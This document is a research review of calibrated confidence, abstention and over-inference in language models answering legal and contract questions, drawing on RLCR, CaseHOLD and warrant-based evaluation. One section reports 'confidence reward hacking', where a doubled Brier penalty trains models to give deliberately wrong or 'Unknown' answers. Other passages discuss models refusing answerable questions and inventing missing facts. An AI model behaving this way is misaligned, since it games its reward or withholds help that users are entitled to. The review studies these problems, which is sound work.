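One remedy is to penalise errors. If a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above L / (1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, that threshold is 75%.

Kalai and colleagues gave GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 4,326 factual questions and stated the scoring rule in each prompt. The models declined more often when the penalty for errors was higher. But with penalties equivalent to 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

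The researchers also tried having the model answer twice and decline if its answers disagreed. With no scoring rule in the prompt, this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, but its right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank the safer version lower.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) trains a model to give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use this reward:

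R = z − (q − z)²

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose a model makes a claim that is right 60% of the time:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a model's answer has probability p of being right and the model states a probability of q, its average reward is 2pq − q². This is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The average reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Statisticians call a formula that gives the highest average reward for honest probabilities a proper scoring rule. The squared difference used here is the Brier score.

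Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from two paragraphs mixed in with others. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions. To measure calibration, they grouped answers by stated confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. If a model gives 100 answers with a stated confidence of 0.9 and 60 are right, the error for that group is 0.3.

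| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

In a separate experiment on mathematics, RLCR gave a calibration error of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for the ordinary reward, at almost the same accuracy. Changing the reward improved calibration more than changing the prompt did. When the researchers asked the conventionally trained model to analyse its own uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

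Good calibration alone doesn't tell a reader which answers to check. A model that was right 62% of the time and stated 0.62 for every answer would be perfectly calibrated, but its figures wouldn't help the reader choose. The RLCR model's confidence figures are helpful for this but far from reliable. On HotpotQA, it gave a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 69% of the time, where chance would be 50%.

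The error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests is a bigger concern for law, since a firm's contracts will rarely resemble the training data. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models with RLCR on mathematics and found similar errors, of 0.20 to 0.28, on other subjects. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters also scored 7 points lower on mathematics than it did with the ordinary reward. Their method, which also asks the model how sure it is of its reasoning, reduced the errors on other subjects to between 0.16 and 0.19.

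These experiments also used a different target from the one a contract reader needs. When Damani and colleagues removed the relevant paragraphs, a model that remembered the answer still earned the full reward. It was learning how likely its answer was to be true, whether or not the text supported it. To train a model to report its confidence in entailment, one would have to keep the formula but set z to 1 only when the model's verdict on what the text entails was right.

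A calibrated confidence figure lets each user choose how cautious to be. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first put the user's threshold in the prompt and trained a model with 4 billion parameters to decline when its confidence was below that threshold. The threshold had little effect, and the model declined too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty. They then had the model state its confidence, so that software could apply the threshold afterwards. Averaging the rewards over all thresholds, each equally likely, gave exactly the RLCR formula.

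### When a wrong answer earns more

A small change to the formula can train a model to give wrong answers on purpose. Suppose a developer doubles the Brier penalty to improve calibration. If the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right, giving it with 30% confidence now scores −0.12 on average, while giving a certainly wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0. Under the original formula, the best answer scores 0.09 on average, so it still beats the wrong one.

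Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. They require that:

- more confidence never lowers f or raises g;
- honest confidence earns at least as much on average as any other figure;
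- when confidence is honest, a better chance of being right never lowers the average reward.

They prove that a reward meets these conditions exactly when f′(c) / (c − 1) = g′(c) / c, this ratio is never positive, and f is at least as large as g as confidence approaches zero. f′ and g′ are the slopes of f and g. The RLCR reward meets the conditions because the ratio is always −2 and both f and g are 0 at zero confidence. Doubling the penalty lowers f to −1 at zero confidence while g stays at 0, so the reward no longer meets them, but any penalty weight up to 1 does.

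Tan and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-3B on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing:

| Reward | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with double penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the double penalty, the model lost proportionally more accuracy on harder questions, as the theory predicts. A legal model trained this way might decline to interpret the most difficult clauses, where a client most needs help. The double penalty barely changed accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to almost zero on another.

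Some of the models that gamed the reward answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The researchers counted this seemingly modest answer as wrong because every question had a known answer. With contracts, however, "not mentioned" is often the right answer. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model that lacks information should say so with full confidence or guess with almost no confidence. When a contract doesn't address the question, the better answer is surely a confident "not mentioned", and a developer can encourage it by labelling those items and giving that answer the full reward.

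### When experts disagree

If six lawyers in ten accept a reading of a clause and four reject it, labelling the reading "right" by majority would train the model to state a confidence of 1. If the developer instead picks one lawyer's verdict at random each time the item comes up, the reading is labelled right 60% of the time, and the RLCR reward is highest when the model states a confidence of 0.6. The stated confidence then estimates the share of lawyers who would accept the reading.

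Random labels would be a mistake if the target were strict entailment. Annotators also disagree about strict entailment, but usually because one of them is wrong or the statement is ambiguous. The developer should settle the label or rewrite the statement.

A model can also list several answers, each with its own confidence. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to do this for medical diagnosis, where the symptoms can fit several conditions. In one example, the model gave tuberculosis 0.40, pneumonia 0.30 and bronchitis 0.30. The reward was the number of acceptable answers minus the average squared error of the confidences.

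The researchers compared this with sampling three answers from a model they had trained with RLCR to give one at a time. The new model scored higher for finding acceptable diagnoses (0.77 against 0.65) and used less than half as many tokens. But its first answer was acceptable only 43% of the time, against 55% for the single-answer model, so a client who reads only the first answer would be worse off.

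Before *Pulsifer*, a legal version could have listed both readings of the "and" in the safety valve, with a figure for each. The figures could add up to at most 100% if they were the chances that the Supreme Court would adopt each reading, but to more if they were the shares of lawyers who thought each reading defensible, since a lawyer can find both defensible. Puri and colleagues, who did not test legal questions, make the same distinction and cap the total at 100% only when there is a single right answer.

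### When no listed authority is right

Lawyers often need to know whether any of the cases they have found supports a point. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested models on this using the 5,314 test items in CaseHOLD, a dataset of passages from US court opinions. Each passage cites a case, and the model must choose which of five holdings (statements of what a court decided) the passage attributes to that case. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and in 1,670 items replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case.

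The test covered six ordinary language models and four "decision models". A decision model is built on a language model but returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Jev, released in September 2026, was the first. The table shows six of the ten models.

| Model (October 2026) | Type | Chose a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right |
|---|---|---|---|
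| Jev | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Language | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Language | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Language | 81.1% | 2.6% |

The language models were cheap ones on their lowest reasoning settings, so a developer's best model might do better. Still, the results suggest that these models tend not to choose "none" even when the prompt offers it.

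In a pilot, Demir asked GPT-6 Luna to state its confidence along with each answer. It chose a holding for 60% of the items that had no correct one, with an average confidence of 0.91, which would have given a user little reason to doubt those choices.

Demir also trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 CaseHOLD items with the right answers. Its calibration error fell from 0.504 to 0.023, so a small model can learn to be well calibrated on a legal task. When one of the holdings was right, the model chose "none" 7.2% of the time, down from 58.1% before training. But when none was right, it chose a holding 38.1% of the time, up from 21.8%. A user would still need to set a threshold to avoid many of those errors.

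Comparing two models' answers can help without any training. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of items, but a person would have to check 12.7% of items unnecessarily, up from 3.0%. The share of correct answers hardly changed.

CaseHOLD tests whether a model can recognise that a holding is missing, which is simpler than recognising that a contract doesn't address a question. The model has five candidates to reject, whereas any clause in a contract may suggest an answer.

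### Reasoning training can make declining rarer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that two models detected missing information less often when they reasoned for longer. The benchmark combines 20 datasets that include questions with no known answer, false premises or essential details missing. For some, the researchers took a mathematics or science problem and deleted everything before the final question.

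Researchers compared DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, which developers made by adding reasoning training to existing models, with those original models. The reasoning versions recognised on average 24% fewer of the questions they should have declined, and they often invented the missing details. Their written reasoning expressed more doubt than their final answers did. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have internal signs that a problem is unsolvable but fail to say so.

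Allowing s1.1 more reasoning improved its accuracy, but its ability to decline stayed the same or got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. A prompt that described when to decline helped both ordinary and reasoning models. Answers were classified as declining or not by an automatic judge that agreed with human labels only 88% of the time, so small differences are unreliable.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the finding may not hold for the strongest models of December 2026, but its likely cause is still relevant. Kirichenko and colleagues compared copies of Tülu 3 from successive training stages and found that the model declined to answer less often after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Earlier training on example answers had also made it worse at recognizing missing context, perhaps because few of the examples had context missing.

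*Beyond Case Law* (2026) suggests that models can respond correctly when statutory text is missing, but do so unreliably. Models received only part of the law relevant to each question, and the correct response was to report that it was insufficient. GPT-4o did this in 72.1% of cases and Qwen3-32B in 54.4%.

### Stated confidence and the people who read it

Most people who use chatbots for legal questions see no calibrated probabilities. They can ask the chatbot how sure it is, but its answer may be unreliable. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave three chatbots 60 scenarios in Indian contract law and asked for a verdict on each, with a confidence rating from 1 to 10.

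| Chatbot (early 2026) | Right, out of 60 | Average confidence | Wrong with a confidence of 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 53 | 9.4 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 46 | 8.8 | 9 |
| Meta AI | 41 | 9.1 | 19 |

Meta AI gave a confidence of 9 or 10 out of 10 for all 19 of its errors. If we treat 9.1 out of 10 as 91%, Meta AI's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 23 percentage points, and ChatGPT's by about 6. But average confidence was high for all three chatbots, so users could not have relied on it to tell which was the least accurate.

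One question was whether a 2018 amendment on enforcing contracts applied to older agreements. India's Supreme Court had ruled in 2022 that it did not, but withdrew that judgment in late 2024. The researchers wanted the chatbots to flag the uncertainty, but Meta AI treated the point as settled, with a confidence of 10. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it told each chatbot to act as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict.

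The same study surveyed 380 law students in India, but it did not test whether they could spot errors in the chatbots' answers. About 53% said they checked citations only "sometimes". Students who had repeatedly come across invented cases rated how often they checked at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one. Encountering invented cases may make students more careful, but it is equally possible that students who rarely check don't notice them.

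Developers can offer better-calibrated confidence figures than the ones a model states. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence, but only 0.03 to 0.11 for the statistically corrected probabilities that the models assigned to their answers. Stated confidence still helped predict when a model would decline to answer, so it contains some information that the probabilities don't.

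### The cost of declining too often

A model that declines every question never over-infers, but nobody would use it. Jev was the most cautious of Demir's decision models, and it missed the right holding in about a quarter of the items that had one. If a tenant asks whether she may keep a cat and the lease clearly allows it, a refusal could lead her to pay for legal advice or give up the cat. Users can also learn to ignore refusals if they see them often.

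How often a model should decline depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a wrong answer is k times as bad as an unnecessary check by a lawyer. Accepting the answer without a check is then worthwhile only if its chance of being right is above 1 − 1/k, which is 80% when k is 5 and 90% when k is 10.

Demir scores systems in the same way. If the two mistakes carry the same penalty, Gemini alone does slightly better than Gemini with pplx-decider as a check (a total penalty of 21.4 per 100 items against 22.1). If the penalty for a wrong citation is five times as large, the pair does far better (59.7 against 95.0). If it is ten times as large, the best policy for most pairs of models is to send more than half the items to a person. Demir found no estimate of the real ratio in legal research, and it presumably differs between a first draft and an appeal brief.

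A refusal is more useful if it tells the reader what to look for. In *Abstain-R1*, Zhai, Liang and Kang argue that a model should explain what is missing when it declines, and they propose a reward for training it to do so. If a model reports only that it can't tell whether employees may see a file, a lawyer has to read the whole contract. If it adds that it found no definition of "Representatives", she can start by looking for one.

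## How should an answer report what a text suggests but does not entail?

Many legal questions call for something between an answer and a refusal, because the text settles part of the question and only suggests an answer to the rest. A model might, for example, point out that "Representatives" is not defined. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, proposes a way to decide which claims an answer should make, limit or withhold.

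### Claims and the authority behind them

Taranukhin and Shwartz check whether each legal claim in an answer has a warrant, meaning a legal source that justifies making the claim. The source must exist, support the claim, apply to the user's situation, be current and have the legal status that the answer gives it. An answer that presents a dissenting judge's view as binding law does not meet the last requirement, even if it quotes the judge accurately.

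They check only consequential claims, meaning those that could change what a user does. In a public tool, a claim is consequential if a reasonable layperson might act differently because of it. In a lawyer's tool, a claim is consequential if it would need a source in a brief or memo. "You have 30 days to appeal" is consequential, but "deadlines vary" usually isn't.

Each consequential claim gets one of seven support labels. The examples below apply them to the supplier's rule, except for the last.

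| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct support | The source states the claim, and its conditions are met | The supplier may keep a consenting customer's records for two years |
| Inferential support | The claim follows by a stated legal step, such as a definition | Agreement by email is enough, because the Act defines "writing" to include email |
| Partial support | The source supports only a narrower claim | The supplier may keep any customer's records for two years |
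| Contradiction | The source refutes the claim | The supplier may never keep customer records |
| No address | The source is on the subject but silent on the claim | The customer can withdraw her agreement |
| Out of scope | The source doesn't apply, for example because of place or date | The rule governs a supplier in another country |
| Unsettled | Valid sources conflict, or none resolves the question | Before *Pulsifer*, one three-point offence ruled out the safety valve |

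This standard is close to the lawyer's reading because it accepts steps that rely on definitions and other rules. But it has no label for a meaning that the wording only suggests. For the ban on keeping records without agreement, one annotator might choose "inferential support", treating the step from "if" to "only if" as a legal inference, while another might choose "no address". Taranukhin and Shwartz warn that annotators may agree less about inferential support than about whether a source exists. An answer can avoid this problem by reporting the ban as a suggestion and stating what it depends on.

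### A real rule and the wrong deadline

Suppose someone loses a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs, and the court enters judgment on 1 May 2026. She asks a chatbot whether she has 30 days to appeal. It answers yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A), which sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases. But Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when the United States or a federal agency is a party, so she has until about the end of June. If she reads the chatbot's answer in mid-June, she may give up an appeal she still has time to file.

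This answer would pass many citation checks, because the rule exists, concerns appeal deadlines and contains the 30-day limit. Only a check against the facts of her case would catch the mistake. If she had lost to a private company, the same answer and citation would have been correct.

Taranukhin and Shwartz suggest an answer that gives the ordinary 30-day limit, explains that the limit is 60 days when a federal agency is a party, and states that the department is a federal agency. The answer also tells the person asking to verify who the parties are and to calculate the exact date under Rule 26.

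### Six ways to respond

The framework separates two decisions: whether a source supports a claim, and what the model should do about it. A model can respond in six ways, and a good answer often combines several:

- Answer, if the source supports the claim on the facts given. The user who lost to a private company can hear that she has 30 days.
- Narrow, if the source supports only part of what the user asked, as with the claim that every civil appeal is due in 30 days.
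- Ask, if a missing fact would change the answer. A tenant without heating who wants to know the deadline for a claim needs to give her location and the date she notified the landlord.
- Warn, if a foreseeable mistake could do serious harm, such as missing a deadline because local rules differ.
- Correct, if the question rests on a false premise. Someone who asks why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision should learn that she joined the majority.
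- Abstain, if the model can't support any useful claim. Usually it should decline only the specific conclusion it can't support and still help with the rest.

Annotators score an answer by comparing its mix of responses with a reference mix, but some errors override the comparison. For example, if the stakes are high and the answer states an unsupported deadline as settled law, it gets no credit for its choice of response, no matter how many sensible warnings it includes.

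The framework also weights unsupported claims by the harm they could do. The error rate is the total weight of the claims that are unsupported, too broad or out of scope, divided by the total weight of all consequential claims. Suppose an answer makes two low-risk claims, each weighted 1, and states a deadline, weighted 5. If only the deadline is wrong, the error rate is 5/7, or 71%, although two of the three claims are sound. A developer could lower this rate by adding unnecessary but well-supported claims, so a report should also give the number of bad claims.

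Taranukhin and Shwartz tried their labels on six prompts, including the ones about appeals, heating and Justice Ginsburg. They wrote three answers to each prompt by hand: one that usually stated a general rule too broadly, one blanket refusal and one suitably limited answer. Linking the claims in these 18 answers to their sources produced 42 claim-source pairs.

All 18 answers passed the checks for real and relevant sources. According to the published labels, only seven were adequate: the six limited answers and the plain "yes" to the user who had lost to a private company. The six refusals made no unsupported claims, but each failed because it withheld something useful that the model could have supported.

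The pilot did not test any deployed system. The researchers wrote the flawed answers to cite real sources but go wrong in other ways. The results therefore show that the labels can separate these faults, but not how often they occur in chatbot answers. The researchers propose a follow-up test with 20 to 50 prompts and answers from several public systems.

### A summary in three parts

An overstated summary of the supplier's rule might read:

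> Suppliers need written agreement to keep customer records and must delete them after two years.

A more faithful version separates what the rule states from what a reader might infer:

> Under the rule, the supplier may keep a customer's records for up to two years if she agrees in writing. The wording suggests, but does not entail, that the supplier may not keep them without written agreement or for longer than two years. That reading assumes that the law forbids keeping customer records unless a provision permits it, and that no other provision does. The rule leaves open whether the supplier must delete the records when the permission ends and whether the customer can withdraw her agreement.

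Each part needs a different check. The stated part must pass the strict test. For the suggested part, a reviewer checks whether the conclusion follows once she adds the assumption, and then whether the assumption is true. (Wang and Gilpin's proposed software would search for a minimal set of such assumptions.) For the open part, she searches the rest of the statute for an answer.

If she finds the tax clause, its six-year duty belongs in the stated part. The suggested limits no longer apply to tax records, but they may still be right for other records. A single confident sentence wouldn't show her which words to change.

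A summary can't list every question the rule leaves open, such as whether the supplier may charge for copies or store the records abroad. The test for consequential claims helps here too, so a summary should include an open question only if a reader might otherwise assume an answer and act on it. Many customers would assume that they can change their minds, so the summary should say that the rule leaves withdrawal open.

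The summary's wording can also mislead. "The rule does not forbid suppliers to keep records without agreement" is true, but a customer will probably take it to mean that suppliers may do so. "The rule neither permits nor forbids this" avoids that suggestion.

### Writing for different readers

A lawyer needs enough detail to check each step. Taranukhin and Shwartz suggest that she may want a table of claims, exact sources and the current status of those sources. For the supplier's rule, it could look like this:

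| Claim | Support in the rule | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| With written agreement, the supplier may keep records for up to two years | Stated | Whether the rule is in force and whether another provision overrides it |
| Without agreement, the supplier may not keep them | Suggested | Whether the law forbids keeping records by default, and whether any other provision permits it |
| The customer can withdraw her agreement | Not addressed | Data-protection law and the agreement she signed |

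A compliance officer needs instructions that her staff can follow. For customers who have signed, the firm may keep records for up to two years. For other customers, staff should ask counsel before deleting anything, because keeping the records could break one law and deleting them another, and they can't undo a deletion. If the firm chooses to collect a signature from every customer, its manual should record this as company policy, or a later employee may mistake it for a legal requirement.

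Consumers need a much shorter answer, but the model often has to ask them for more information first. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) argue that legal benchmarks use questions that lawyers have already tidied up. People without lawyers leave out important facts, bury others in long stories and bring mistaken ideas about the law. In US state courts, about three-quarters of civil cases involve at least one person without a lawyer.

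Models don't reliably notice what is missing. Lou and Shin cite research by Yang and colleagues in which models silently filled in information missing from the prompt 41.1% of the time. Lou and Shin think the most worrying outcome, and probably the most common, is that the model accepts the user's mistaken premise and bases its answer on it.

For example, a customer might ask, "I never signed anything, so how do I make the company delete my records?" She has already inferred both the ban and the duty to delete. A model that goes straight to drafting a demand letter has accepted her reading without examining it. A better reply would be:

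> This rule doesn't give the company permission to keep your records, because you didn't agree in writing. But it doesn't forbid keeping them either, and another law might allow or even require it. Which country are you in, and what kind of records are they?

This reply corrects her premise and asks for the facts that matter, without using the words "entailment" or "assumption". She also learns straight away that the company can't rely on this rule.

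### Developers' published rules

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. One of the document's five core values is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this includes models being truthful about their uncertainty. That supports marking the no-consent ban as a suggestion. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) had already listed expressing uncertainty as a way to reduce the impact of errors.

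KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a section on how models should use context such as earlier conversations, stored memories and files. Under it, a model should distinguish what a user told it from what it inferred. If something is unclear, sensitive or costly, the model should state its assumption or ask. In one example, a program that automatically pays bills checks with the user before paying a payee whose bank details have changed.

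This guidance concerns what a model infers about its user, but it would work just as well for contracts. A model that must not present a guess about a user's preferences as her own words could also avoid presenting a guess about a lease as the lease's actual wording.

In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI writes that models also need to go beyond interpreting specific instructions and understand people's intentions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model fails where users most need its abilities if it follows instructions only literally, but is "substituting its own judgment" for theirs if it privately decides what they "really" want. Under the Spec, the model should raise consequences the user may have overlooked and leave the decision to her.

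That is a good reason to mention an open question unprompted. A customer who asks only how long a supplier may keep her records might want to know, before she signs, that the rule doesn't give her a right to withdraw. But interpreting her question generously doesn't justify doing the same with the rule. If she hopes to withdraw later, the model should look for a right to do so and report what it finds. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that models should not tell people what they seem to want to hear.

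Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models with the principles and rules of action in OpenAI's Model Spec. With either approach, someone still has to test whether a model marks its inferences when it summarises a contract. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) reports consistent gaps between the behaviour of 16 earlier models and guidelines from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

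### Will readers notice the qualifications?

A careful answer is of little use if people read only its first line. The opposite problem is an assistant so strict that it tells them only what they could have found by reading the document themselves.

A study of privacy policies gives some idea of what readers want. *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* (Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann, 2026) introduces PRISMe, a browser extension that assesses the policy of the website a user is visiting, shows an overview and lets the user ask questions in a chat. The 22 participants, whose knowledge of privacy varied, liked the clear overviews and being able to ask for more detail, but some worried that the model might invent things.

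The researchers then found eight kinds of problem in the model's responses, including invented content, generic answers and euphemistic language. A euphemism can hide a risk without adding a false statement, so a check for unsupported claims could miss it.

They also reran the participants' questions on a version that searched the policy for relevant passages before answering. This eliminated the invented content, but some questions that went beyond the policy now received the reply "The privacy policy does not provide sufficient context to reliably answer this question." That reply avoids over-inference, but it leaves out what the policy suggests and where else the user could look, both of which the three-part form would include.

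The study is small and mainly qualitative, so it can't show how often readers mistake an inference for a term of the policy. To test this directly, researchers could give people different versions of the same summary and ask which statements the policy guarantees. It isn't enough that readers feel better informed, because a confident but overstated summary could have the same effect.

Earlier research that Freiberger and colleagues review suggests that people want interpretation as well as accuracy. Windl and colleagues tested a tool that displayed relevant details from a site's privacy policy next to parts of the page, such as the cookie banner. Users asked for less text but also wanted the tool to explain how serious each threat was. Freiberger and colleagues also note that people may still struggle to understand a tool that answers with direct quotations from the policy. An assistant should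 therefore draw likely inferences and mark them as inferences. It can also say when nearly every lawyer would accept one.

Shortening an answer has risks. In research that Taranukhin and Shwartz review, highlighting critical practices could make readers more aware of them, but omitting well-known facts to make room could lower awareness overall. Taranukhin and Shwartz accept that summaries may need less documentation than advice about deadlines, so a reader who wants only the gist doesn't need the table meant for a lawyer.

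PRISMe uses layers, with an overview first and more detail on request. A legal summary could do the same, but its first layer must be accurate on its own because some readers will never open the next one. Conditions such as "if the customer agrees in writing" should stay in the main sentence, since a reader who skips them will misunderstand the rule. An inference should appear with "probably" and its main assumption, whereas GPT-4o's answer about erasing data held by IEEE opened with an unqualified "Yes". Exact sources and less urgent open questions can go in the second layer.
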